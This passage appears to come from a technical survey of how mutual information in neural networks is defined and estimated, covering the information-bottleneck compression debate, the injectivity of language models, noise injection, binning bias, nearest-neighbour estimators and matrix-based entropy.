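The argument requires a function that always rises, and the common ReLU function does not, because it replaces all negative numbers with zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron is active on half of the 4,096 inputs, with a different value for each, and outputs zero on the other half. The 2,048 active values each have probability 1/4,096, and zero has probability 1/2:

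H(T) = 2,048 × (1/4,096) × 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 bits

The neuron therefore keeps 6.5 of the 12 bits. The same calculation for other levels of activity gives:

| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | H(T) |
|---|---|
| all | 12 bits |
| 1/2 | 6.5 bits |
| 1/4 | 3.31 bits |
| 1/16 | 0.84 bits |
| none | 0 bits |

These numbers are finite and differ between neurons, but they depend only on how often each neuron is active. A neuron that responds to every picture of a cat gets the same number as one that responds to an equally large but arbitrary set of pictures.

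The information a neuron carries about the label can be misleading too. Suppose the label is a balanced yes/no function of the input, and the neuron is active on a random half of the inputs, unrelated to the label. When the neuron is active, its exact value identifies the input and therefore the label, but when it is silent, yes and no remain equally likely. The neuron carries 0.5 bits about the label without encoding anything that distinguishes yes from no in general.

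The information loss also nearly disappears when several neurons are read together. If ten ReLU neurons are each active on half of the inputs, independently, all ten output zero on only about 4 of the 4,096 inputs. With generic weights, the ten neurons together carry 11.998 bits. For continuous inputs, even one ReLU neuron carries infinite information if its output varies continuously over a range of inputs that has positive probability.

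### When the input determines the label

A related problem arises even when I(X;T) is finite. In most classification datasets each input has a single correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the bottleneck objective then offers very little choice of solutions. All the information T keeps about the input can also be about the label, up to H(Y) bits. Any further bits don't help predict the label.

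The best T is therefore a constant for any β below 1 and a copy of the label for any β above 1, as in the earlier example of two coins. No value of β makes a compromise between these the only best solution. At β = 1 many solutions tie, including some that are not useful summaries. For example, if the label is a fair coin, a T that copies the label half of the time and is otherwise blank carries 0.5 bits about the input and 0.5 bits about the label. This is the most information about the label that T can carry at that level of compression, but the compression comes only from discarding the label at random.

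The label information can also be the same in every layer. If a network classifies every training input correctly, its last layer carries all H(Y) bits of information about the label on those inputs. The data-processing inequality implies that all earlier layers do too. The layers can still differ in how much they compress the input, but this compression loses no label information.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a noisy two-neuron bottleneck. As they varied β, they found only three kinds of solution: no compression, one cluster of activations per digit, and a single cluster for all the digits. Squaring the compression term produced intermediate solutions, but these weren't meaningful. In one, a single cluster held eight of the ten digits, and other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

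### Language models almost never merge two prompts

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states in decoder-only transformers. These are the standard kind of language model, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The internal state here is the final vector at the last token, which the model uses to predict what comes next. The result holds even though transformers seem likely to lose information, since attention averages many vectors into one and normalisation steps discard the original scale.

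The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every part of the model must be real-analytic, meaning smooth enough that a power series describes it near each point. GELU, an activation function common in language models, meets this condition, but ReLU does not. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability 1, no two different prompts produce the same last-token state.

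The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the model can pass on the last token's embedding and position. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can put almost all its weight on the first mismatch and copy that token. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability 1, and the same holds for all pairs at once because there are finitely many.

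The result still holds after training. A gradient-descent step is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones, and it is locally invertible except on a set of weights with zero volume. The step therefore has zero probability of moving randomly initialized weights into the zero-volume set where two prompts give the same activations.

Therefore, I(X;T) = H(X) for the last-token state, whatever the distribution of prompts. For 100,000 different, equally likely prompts, the mutual information is 16.6 bits whether the model is small or large.

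Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found none in any layer. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest states were 0.001 apart. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

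Collisions are still possible outside the theorem's conditions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping them leaves the activations unchanged. Rounding numbers to a few levels (quantisation) also breaks the smoothness assumption, although rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions in the tests. On real hardware, some collisions must exist. A state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which hold 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, while each token in a prompt can be any of about 128,000, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. This has little effect on measurements because any real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those prompts.

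Information can be present in a network's states but hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small by trying tokens at each position until one reproduced the recorded state, and got every token right in 100 prompts. Their method needs the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone as an open problem. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. A longer and wider search raised this to 97.5%. The states held the same information in both cases, but the second search used more computation to read them. Measures of usable information try to account for this difference.

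### Does the result apply to a single head?

The theorem covers the complete last-token state, not a single head or neuron. Much of the proof seems to carry over to a head, but this is an inference. A head's output is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so two prompts give the same output either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. Training avoids such zero-volume sets for any component. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the head gives the two prompts different outputs, and a head that copies the first mismatching token usually does this. The head's small size doesn't prevent this, since a single number can distinguish all the inputs in a dataset.

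This step can fail. Some models use position only to compare queries with keys, so the value vectors in the first layer depend only on the token. If a prompt repeats one token, and the model adds no special token at the start, these value vectors are identical. The attention weights sum to one, so a first-layer head outputs the same vector for two copies of the token as for two hundred. On a dataset with both prompts, the mutual information between the input and the head's output is therefore less than H(X).

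For ordinary text, I(X;T) for a head at the last position is probably still equal to H(X), or very close to it. It would then be nearly the same for a head that copies names, a head that tracks punctuation and a head with random weights.

### The dispute over compression

The problem became widely known through a dispute about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks on 4,096 equally likely 12-bit inputs, each with a yes/no label. They sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal bins and computed the information from the binned values. They then plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis.

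The points moved in two phases. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and believed it was largely why the networks avoided overfitting. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random sample of the data at each step.

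Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result, but the compression in the hidden layers disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU there. Tanh networks still compressed when every step used the full training set, which removes the randomness of the updates. They also found networks that generalised well without compressing, and others that compressed but generalised badly.

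A model with a single neuron shows why the activation function matters. Saxe and colleagues multiplied a normally distributed input by a weight, applied tanh and sorted the results into 30 bins. With a small weight, the outputs stay close to zero and fill only a few bins. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, so the measured information rises. With a very large weight, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. Training tends to increase the weights, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its active outputs keep spreading into new bins as the weight grows.

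The argument continued during peer review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found neither phase.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues recalculated the curves for the original tanh network with smaller and smaller bins. The rise and fall flattened out, and every layer's curve approached ln(4,096), which is about 8.3 nats or 12 bits, the same amount that a single generic neuron carries. The true mutual information was constant, so the original curves could not have shown it falling.

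But the curves in the earlier experiments did track how tightly activations cluster. Binned entropy is high when activations are spread over many bins, and it drops when training gathers them into tight clusters, because many inputs then fall into the same bin. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed with scatter plots and pairwise distances that activations for inputs of the same class moved together as the binned information fell. Binning can miss this clustering in wide layers, though. In a digit classifier with more than a hundred neurons in some layers, even two bins per neuron separated nearly all 10,000 images, so the entropy stayed near its maximum throughout training.

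Later results fit this explanation. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell adjusted their estimators to the range of the activations and found compression in some networks without saturating activation functions such as tanh. The amount of compression varied widely with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with generalisation. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), Geiger compared 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five found none and nine gave mixed results. Many used different estimators, so their graphs showed different quantities under the same axis labels and did not necessarily conflict.

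Lorenzen and colleagues settled part of the dispute by changing the network instead of the estimator. They rounded activations to a few levels while the network ran, so each layer received only the rounded values and the mutual information could be calculated exactly. On the original task, the output layer always compressed. The last hidden layer of tanh networks also compressed, but no other hidden layer did, in either tanh or ReLU networks. Compression can therefore be a real loss of information in a network with coarse activations, the extreme case being binary networks, whose neurons have only two values.

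The proposed link between compression and generalisation is poorly supported. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a tanh network, trained on 30% of the data, that compressed despite doing much worse on new inputs than on its training data. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

### Adding noise

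Rounding is one way to make I(X;T) informative, and random noise is another. Goldfeld and colleagues add an independent Gaussian random number to the output of every hidden neuron:

T_l = f_l(T_{l−1}) + Z_l

Here f_l is the ordinary computation of layer l, and Z_l is noise with standard deviation σ for each neuron. The next layer receives the noisy value both during and after training, so the noise is part of the network and the data-processing inequality holds from layer to layer. Very small differences between activations disappear in the noise, so they no longer count as information.

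One of their examples uses a single tanh neuron and four equally likely inputs: −3, −1, 1 and 3. Only the last belongs to the positive class. At the start the weight is zero, so the four outputs coincide and the neuron carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if the noise is small enough for all four to be distinguished, they carry 2 bits. Then the three outputs of the negative class gather near −1. The information falls to 1.5 bits when two of them have merged and to 0.81 bits when all three have. Since 0.81 bits is the entropy of the class, the neuron has then lost exactly the information that is irrelevant to the task.

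A small amount of noise hardly affects performance. Goldfeld and colleagues trained digit classifiers with different noise levels, from eight random starting points each, and counted errors on the validation images:

| Network | Errors (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

Up to σ = 0.1, the internal activations also remained similar to those of the network without noise. A researcher can therefore study a noisy network as an approximation of an ordinary one, but only within this range.

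The mutual information is now finite, though there is still no exact formula for it. It equals the difference between two differential entropies, which are the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables:

I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h(T) = −∫ p(t) log p(t) dt

Goldfeld and colleagues estimate h(T) and h(T|X) by sample propagation. They run n inputs through the network and record what the layer computes just before it adds its own noise. They then approximate the distribution of T by placing a Gaussian curve of width σ on each recorded point. For h(T|X), they run each input through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and build a separate distribution for each input. They calculate the entropy of each distribution by drawing random points from it. Subtracting the average entropy for single inputs from the entropy for all inputs gives the mutual information.

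For a layer of d neurons with outputs between −1 and 1, they proved a limit on the expected error:

expected error ≤ [8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n)

The letter c stands for a fixed constant, and n is both the number of inputs and the number of noisy runs per input. Halving the limit takes four times as many samples. The term cᵈ is a bigger problem, because it grows exponentially with d, the number of neurons. Other methods face the same problem, since an earlier proof shows that any good estimator of such entropies needs exponentially many samples as d grows.

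The limit is already impractical for the small network from the dispute. The theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the graph's vertical scale. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million and found that adding more did not change the results. Their curves are probably accurate, since the theorem allows for the worst case and the estimates were stable, but the proof does not guarantee this.

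With this estimator, the noisy tanh network did compress, and the information fell as the activations clustered. Adding a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal stopped most neurons from saturating and so removed nearly all of the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it, which is further evidence that networks can generalise well without compressing.

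### What noise costs

The size of the answer now depends on the noise. If an activation has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

| Noise σ, for s = 1 | I(X;T) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits |

Each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 3.3 bits, without limit. The noise level can also affect whether information appears to rise or fall during training. In the example with four inputs, strong noise makes the three negative inputs impossible to tell apart from the start. The only visible change is the growing distance between the two classes, so the information rises throughout training. Bin width has a similar effect. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly attributes the compression in the tanh experiments to injected randomness.

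Adding noise also removes one of the main attractions of mutual information, which is that rescaling the activations doesn't change it. Multiplying an activation by ten leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but at fixed noise it has the same effect as dividing σ by ten. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, yet the neuron appears to carry more bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with the same property. Setting the noise in proportion to each neuron's typical activation solves this problem, but the result can still change when the space that several neurons span is rotated.

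It also matters whether the noise is part of the network. Many studies add it only for the measurement, so the next layer still receives the clean value. Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the next layer multiplies it by 100. With measurement noise of 0.1 at both points, the first neuron appears to carry 0.007 bits and the second 3.33 bits. Information appears to increase between the layers, which the data-processing inequality rules out. If the noise were part of the network, the next layer would multiply it by 100 as well, so the second neuron could not carry more information than the first.

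## How is mutual information estimated by counting and by distances between samples?

Rounding or noise can make mutual information finite, but its value still depends on unknown probabilities. A researcher must estimate it from N samples, each pairing an activation with a label or another target. With too few samples, the estimate can be far too high or far too low.

### Counting samples in cells

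The plug-in estimator starts from a table of counts. Suppose binning sorts the activations into K cells, and there are M labels. If n(t,y) is the number of samples in cell t with label y, and n(t) and n(y) are the totals for the cell and the label, then

Î(T;Y) = Σ [n(t,y)/N] log₂ [N n(t,y) / (n(t) n(y))]

The hat marks an estimate. The calculation takes one pass through the data, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 30 bins per neuron, one neuron has 30 cells and ten neurons have 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion.

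The estimate is usually too high. Even if an activation has nothing to do with the label, chance puts slightly more of one label in some cells, and the formula counts this imbalance as information. With plenty of samples, the plug-in entropy of a variable with K possible values is too low by about (K − 1)/2N nats on average. The joint entropy covers KM combinations, so it is too low by about (KM − 1)/2N. Since I(T;Y) = H(T) + H(Y) − H(T,Y), the errors combine to

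bias ≈ (K − 1)(M − 1) / 2N nats

With 100 cells, two labels and 1,000 samples, the bias is 99/2,000, or 0.0495 nats. A neuron that carries no information about the label therefore appears to carry about 0.07 bits. An uninformative neuron that fills only ten cells appears to carry less than 0.01 bits, so a ranking of weakly informative neurons can partly reflect how many cells they fill.

One remedy is to subtract the bias given by the formula, but Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger warn in *Estimating Mutual Information* that this first correction is often insufficient. Another is to shuffle the labels, which destroys any real relationship, and subtract the average estimate on the shuffled data from the original estimate. A third is to repeat the estimate on parts of the data and extrapolate to infinite data. In the example, the bias is 0.07 bits with 1,000 samples and 0.14 bits with 500,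 so a straight line through the two estimates, plotted against 1/N, reaches zero at 1/N = 0.

All three remedies fail when the cells far outnumber the samples. If every sample is in its own cell, the cell identifies the sample and therefore its label, so the estimate equals the entropy of the labels. Shuffling the labels gives the same estimate, so subtracting the shuffled estimate from the original leaves zero, however much information the activations carry.

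Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, put the limit of direct counting at about ten cells, even if each is only active or silent. To handle more cells, they assume that neurons respond independently of one another once the stimulus is fixed. They then need only each neuron's firing probability for each stimulus, and compute the information by drawing random responses from this model. In one recording from a mouse's visual cortex, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about which of 32 striped patterns the animal saw.

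The same assumption could hide the interactions that matter in a circuit if it were applied to an artificial network, with labels in place of stimuli. For two neurons whose xor is the label, the model gives 0 bits instead of 1, because neither neuron's probabilities change with the label. The model can also overestimate the information. If two neurons are identical copies of a signal that matches a fair-coin label 90% of the time, together they carry 0.53 bits about the label, but the model gives 0.74 because it treats their errors as independent. Li and colleagues found that their model missed strong correlations between neurons in a salamander's retina.

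### Binary networks and the ceiling at log₂ N

The plug-in estimate of the entropy H(T), which equals I(X;T) in a deterministic network, has the opposite bias: it is too low. N samples can show at most N different patterns, so the estimate can never exceed log₂ N. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated this with artificial data of known entropy, drawing 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent binary variables. When the variables were fair coin flips, the true entropy rose by one bit per variable, up to 20 bits, but the estimates began to fall below it at seven or eight variables and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits.

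This ceiling remains in binary networks, even though their true entropy is finite because a layer of d neurons has at most 2ᵈ patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger concluded from known results on entropy estimation that about 800 samples allow reliable estimates for a layer of up to seven binary neurons, and 10,000 samples for a layer of up to ten. By this standard, a single attention head with 64 dimensions is far too large for direct counting, even if each dimension takes only two values.

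They then trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, and nearly all the layers they measured were within these limits. The tasks were the 12-bit problem from the original dispute over compression, handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The set-ups also differed in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Each network trained for 3,000 passes through the data.

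To measure compression, Nothnagel and Geiger compared the highest value of I(X;T) during training with its average over the last 50 passes:

compression = (highest value − final average) / highest value

In a large majority of the experiments, the layer lost at least 25% of its peak information about the input. One network trained on digits ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that its last hidden layer produced roughly one pattern per digit. But the measured loss is positive whenever the final value is below the peak, even if the information is rising again at the end of training, so a positive value is weak evidence for a separate, late compression phase.

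Binned measurements of ordinary networks usually show an initial rise in information, but in the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information was highest after the first pass. They suggest the difference comes from the small starting weights, which confine an ordinary network's activations to a few bins, whereas a binary neuron turns even tiny values into a random mixture of zeros and ones.

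Networks with more compressed layers were not consistently more accurate on data outside the training set. The table shows the rank correlation between this accuracy and the last hidden layer's final information about the input. A negative correlation means that networks with more compressed layers tended to be more accurate.

| Dataset | Hidden layers (number of neurons) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
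| 12-bit problem | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 1,024, 20, 20, 20, 10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | 1,024, 20, 10, 2 to 10, 10, 20, 10 | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024, 20, 10, 2 to 10, 10 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional layers, then 120, 84, 10 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional layers, then 50 to 120, 20 or 50, 10 | 0.49 |

Of the 19 correlations Nothnagel and Geiger report, 12 are positive and significant at the 5% level, four are negative and significant, and three are not significant. Two of the positive ones come from layers that were too wide for reliable estimates. A layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task, and the entropy alone does not distinguish these cases. The effect of weight decay also varied. In the digit network with a correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy but increased the information about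 the input, which Nothnagel and Geiger found surprising and did not explain.

### When is a count exact?

Lorenzen and colleagues gave each neuron in their rounded networks 256 levels (8 bits). They describe their calculation of mutual information as exact, but Nothnagel and Geiger dispute this. Nothnagel and Geiger reckon that a reliable estimate for eight such neurons, which have 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) possible patterns, would need about 10³⁵ samples.

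Whether the objection applies depends on whether the dataset is the whole population or a sample from it. The 12-bit problem has exactly 4,096 possible inputs, and Lorenzen and colleagues ran all of them through the network. The counts therefore give the true probabilities, so nothing needs estimating and the objection does not apply. It does apply to their digit experiments if the aim is to learn about handwritten digits in general. Even their narrowest layer, with two neurons, has 65,536 possible patterns, nearly as many as the 70,000 images in MNIST.

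That narrow network showed small compression phases in its ReLU layers, averaged over 20 runs, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, but their measured information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. Coarser rounding, to 16 levels, made more layers distinguishable in the 12-bit problem but worsened the fit. An exact count is therefore most informative for networks that are too narrow or too coarsely rounded to perform well.

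Lorenzen and colleagues also show that binning activations only for the analysis can cause the same problem as adding noise only for the measurement. When they sorted the activations of an ordinary ReLU network into 30 bins, the measured information about the label no longer fell steadily from layer to layer, although the data-processing inequality requires it to.

### Measuring distances to nearest neighbours

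An estimator can set its resolution from the samples instead of fixing cells in advance. Kraskov and colleagues introduced the most popular method of this kind in 2004.

1. Treat each activation and its target as one point, after rescaling both variables to a similar spread.
2. Define the distance between two points as the larger of two numbers: the distance between their activations and the distance between their targets.
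3. For each point, find the k-th nearest neighbour and call its distance r.
4. Count the samples whose activation is closer than r, whatever their target. Call this number n_T. Count the samples whose target is closer than r in the same way, and call this number n_Y.
5. Average over all points:

Î(T;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_T + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. The formula compares the number of neighbours that are close in both variables with the number expected by chance. Suppose N = 1,000 and k = 3, so three samples are similar to a given point in both variables. If 50 samples have a similar activation and 50 have a similar target, chance would produce 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 samples similar in both, which is close to three, and the point contributes almost nothing (−0.01 nats).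 If only ten samples are similar in each variable, chance would produce 0.1 samples similar in both, and the point contributes 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits.

The neighbourhoods are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. Using the same r for all three counts makes some of the errors cancel. In every test that Kraskov and colleagues ran on independent variables, the average estimate was zero to within statistical error, though they could not prove that this always holds. Plug-in counting lacks this property. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that the method approaches the true value as the number of samples grows.

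Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4, since a larger k reduces random variation but blurs fine structure. Comparing every pair of points takes time proportional to N², though faster searches exist for variables with few dimensions. The method also assumes that no two samples are tied. Adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ breaks the ties in rounded measurements. Class labels are almost all ties, so a version for mixed data works better for them, such as the one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019).

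### Why strong dependence and high dimension defeat it

The formula also has an upper limit. The k − 1 nearer neighbours always fall within distance r in both variables, so n_T and n_Y are at least k − 1, and the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). For 1,000 samples and k = 3, this limit is 8.6 bits, even for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, where I(X;T) is usually infinite. A larger dataset would raise the limit.

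Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the true information. For two variables, each additional bit doubles the minimum, so 20 bits require at least about a million samples. Their experiments needed more than the minimum. The cause is the assumption that samples are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. If one variable almost determines the other, the samples lie along a thin line and most of the neighbourhood is empty. Their estimator fits a tilted box around the neighbours and corrects for the empty space, which greatly reduces the number of samples needed when the relationship is smooth.

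This limit matters less for information about a label. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of only 3.3 bits, well below the limit. But a large number of dimensions can make even an estimate of one bit inaccurate.

Suppose we have 10,000 samples, with every coordinate independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the activation and the target have one dimension each, a box that holds three samples on average covers about 1.7% of the range in each coordinate. With 13 dimensions each, the box must cover about 73% of the range in each of the 26 coordinates. Even the nearest neighbours then have little in common, and the other 24 coordinates obscure a relationship confined to one pair.

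In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) tested this case with normally distributed data. Two variables shared exactly 1 bit through a single pair of coordinates, and they added unrelated coordinates to both variables. With 13 or more dimensions per variable, the Kraskov estimator never came within 0.1 bits of the correct value, even with 10,000 samples.

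Its estimates can still be useful for comparisons. On pairs of digit images with known mutual information, the estimator gave values that were too low but ranked the datasets well. It also ranked datasets of protein representations well, but underestimated their mutual information by a different amount. Ranking similar variables may therefore be sound, but comparing a head with 64 dimensions to a layer with thousands is much riskier.

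Rescaling activations can also change the estimate, although it doesn't change the true mutual information. Multiplying one irrelevant neuron's activations by 100 makes that neuron dominate the distances between samples in its layer. In one test by Kraskov and colleagues, the method failed on a very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after they took the logarithm of both variables.

### Entropy from a matrix of similarities

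Matrix-based Rényi entropy also uses distances, but makes no attempt to estimate probabilities. For N samples, it starts with a table of similarities between every pair of activations:

K_ij = exp(−‖t_i − t_j‖² / σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly it falls. Dividing the table by N gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N are non-negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do. The entropy is

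S_α(A) = [1/(1 − α)] log₂ Σ λ_i^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes −Σ λ_i log₂ λ_i, which looks like Shannon's formula. For a joint entropy, the method multiplies the similarity tables of two variables entry by entry and rescales the result so that its eigenvalues again sum to 1. It then combines the three entropies in the usual way:

I_α = S_α(A) + S_α(B) − S_α(A,B)

*Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to VGG16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the method multiplied together a separate table for every filter in a layer, and with hundreds of filters the products became too small to compute. The 2019 paper instead treats the whole layer as one long vector, which needs only one table per layer.

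They found a compression phase in several layers on the training data, but only in the output layer on the test data. In a smaller network, stopping training once test performance no longer improved would often have ended it before compression began. They suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, whereas the original claim was that compression prevents it. The VGG16 curves average only two training runs.

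These values are not Shannon bits, because they change when the activations are rescaled, while the true information does not. If two samples have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. Doubling both activations quadruples the squared distance between them, so the similarity falls to 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the entropy rises to 0.88 bits. The method measures how spread out the samples are relative to σ, much as binning measures how tightly they cluster relative to the bins.

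The choice of σ can move the result anywhere between its limits. Tapia and Estévez (2020), in *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders*, point out that both entropy and mutual information approach log N as σ shrinks, and zero as it grows. Wickstrøm and colleagues used batches of 100 samples, so none of their values could exceed about 6.6 bits. They also chose σ for each hidden layer to make its similarities match the labels as closely as possible. This is a reasonable way to reveal classes, but the labels then influence the estimate of how much information the layer carries about them.

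Tapia and Estévez tested the method on normally distributed variables with known mutual information. Two variables with 100 dimensions and a correlation of 0.5 in each dimension share about 21 bits, but the method cannot return more than 7 bits from 128 samples. At 1,000 dimensions, estimates made with an earlier rule for choosing σ were almost exactly 7 bits regardless of the correlation. With their rule, which adjusts σ for scale and dimension, the estimates followed the general shape of the true curve of mutual information against correlation but did not match its values, and they did not reach zero for independent variables.

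Tapia and Estévez also re-examined an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. With 32 neurons in that layer, the earlier rule showed a compression phase, even though near-perfect reconstruction requires the information to survive. The phase disappeared under the new rule and had coincided with a fall in the variance of the activations, so it was probably a change of scale. More samples would help, but the table has N² entries for N samples, and memory limited them to 512 samples at a time. The method can show trends within one network if the kernel width is chosen consistently, but its values should not be read as amounts of Shannon information.

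### Compressing the activations first

Activations with hundreds of dimensions often vary mainly along a few directions or curves. A researcher can therefore map T to a short code E(T) and apply a nearest-neighbour method to the code. Since the code depends on the target only through T, the data-processing inequality gives

I(E(T);Y) ≤ I(T;Y)

The code carries as much information about the target as the original activation does if the code determines the activation, or if the compression discards only noise that is independent of both the remaining signal and the target. Otherwise, the code's information is a lower bound on the activation's. An estimate from the code can still be too high, because the bound applies to the code's true information and the estimator adds its own error.

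A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the bound is close. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, prove that principal component analysis (PCA) can lose all the information. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 100 and no relation to the label, while another has a variance of 1 and determines the label. Reducing them to one dimension with PCA keeps the uninformative neuron, so I(E(T);Y) is zero.

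Butakov and colleagues tested their approach on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, up to 32 × 32 pixels. Two or four hidden numbers determined each image, so the true mutual information between paired images was known. The standard estimators failed completely on the raw pixels. After an autoencoder had compressed the images, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator tracked the true values well with 5,000 samples. This supports the method for data that have only a few underlying dimensions.

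Their measurements of a real network are harder to interpret. They added a little noise to each layer of a digit classifier, compressed the images to four dimensions with an autoencoder, and reduced each layer to four dimensions with PCA. They found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of rises and falls varied from layer to layer. But earlier work they cite estimates the intrinsic dimension of these images at about 12 or 13, so reducing to four dimensions probably loses information. A rise in the estimated mutual information could mean the layer carries more information, or that PCA captures more of what was already there.

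Gowri and colleagues reduce this risk by training the codes to preserve what the two variables share. They train one encoder for each variable and four decoders, which use each code to reconstruct its own variable and predict the other. Compressing the variables separately could discard a single related pair of coordinates among thousands of unrelated ones, but training on prediction favors codes that keep it. They train on half of the samples and apply the Kraskov estimator to the codes of the other half, because overfitting could otherwise create a false relationship between the codes.

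With eight dimensions per code and 2,000 samples, the estimates stayed stable for variables of up to 5,000 dimensions when only a few of those dimensions were related. In 83% of the settings, the method had the smallest error of the four compared. Its advantage disappeared when all the dimensions were related, and it inherits the Kraskov estimator's trouble with nearly deterministic relationships.

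The most relevant evidence for neural networks comes from 1,024-dimensional representations of proteins in a language model trained on protein sequences. Gowri and colleagues built 200 test datasets by pairing representations according to labels with a known relationship. The true mutual information ranged from 0 to 1 bit, and the estimates stayed close to it. In real pairs of interacting proteins, the representations of signalling molecules and their receptors shared about 2.8 bits, and those of kinases (enzymes that modify other proteins) and their targets shared about 0.8 bits. Shuffling the pairs reduced both estimates to nearly zero. A predictor built from the same codes also recognised interactions between proteins held out of its training data better than chance.

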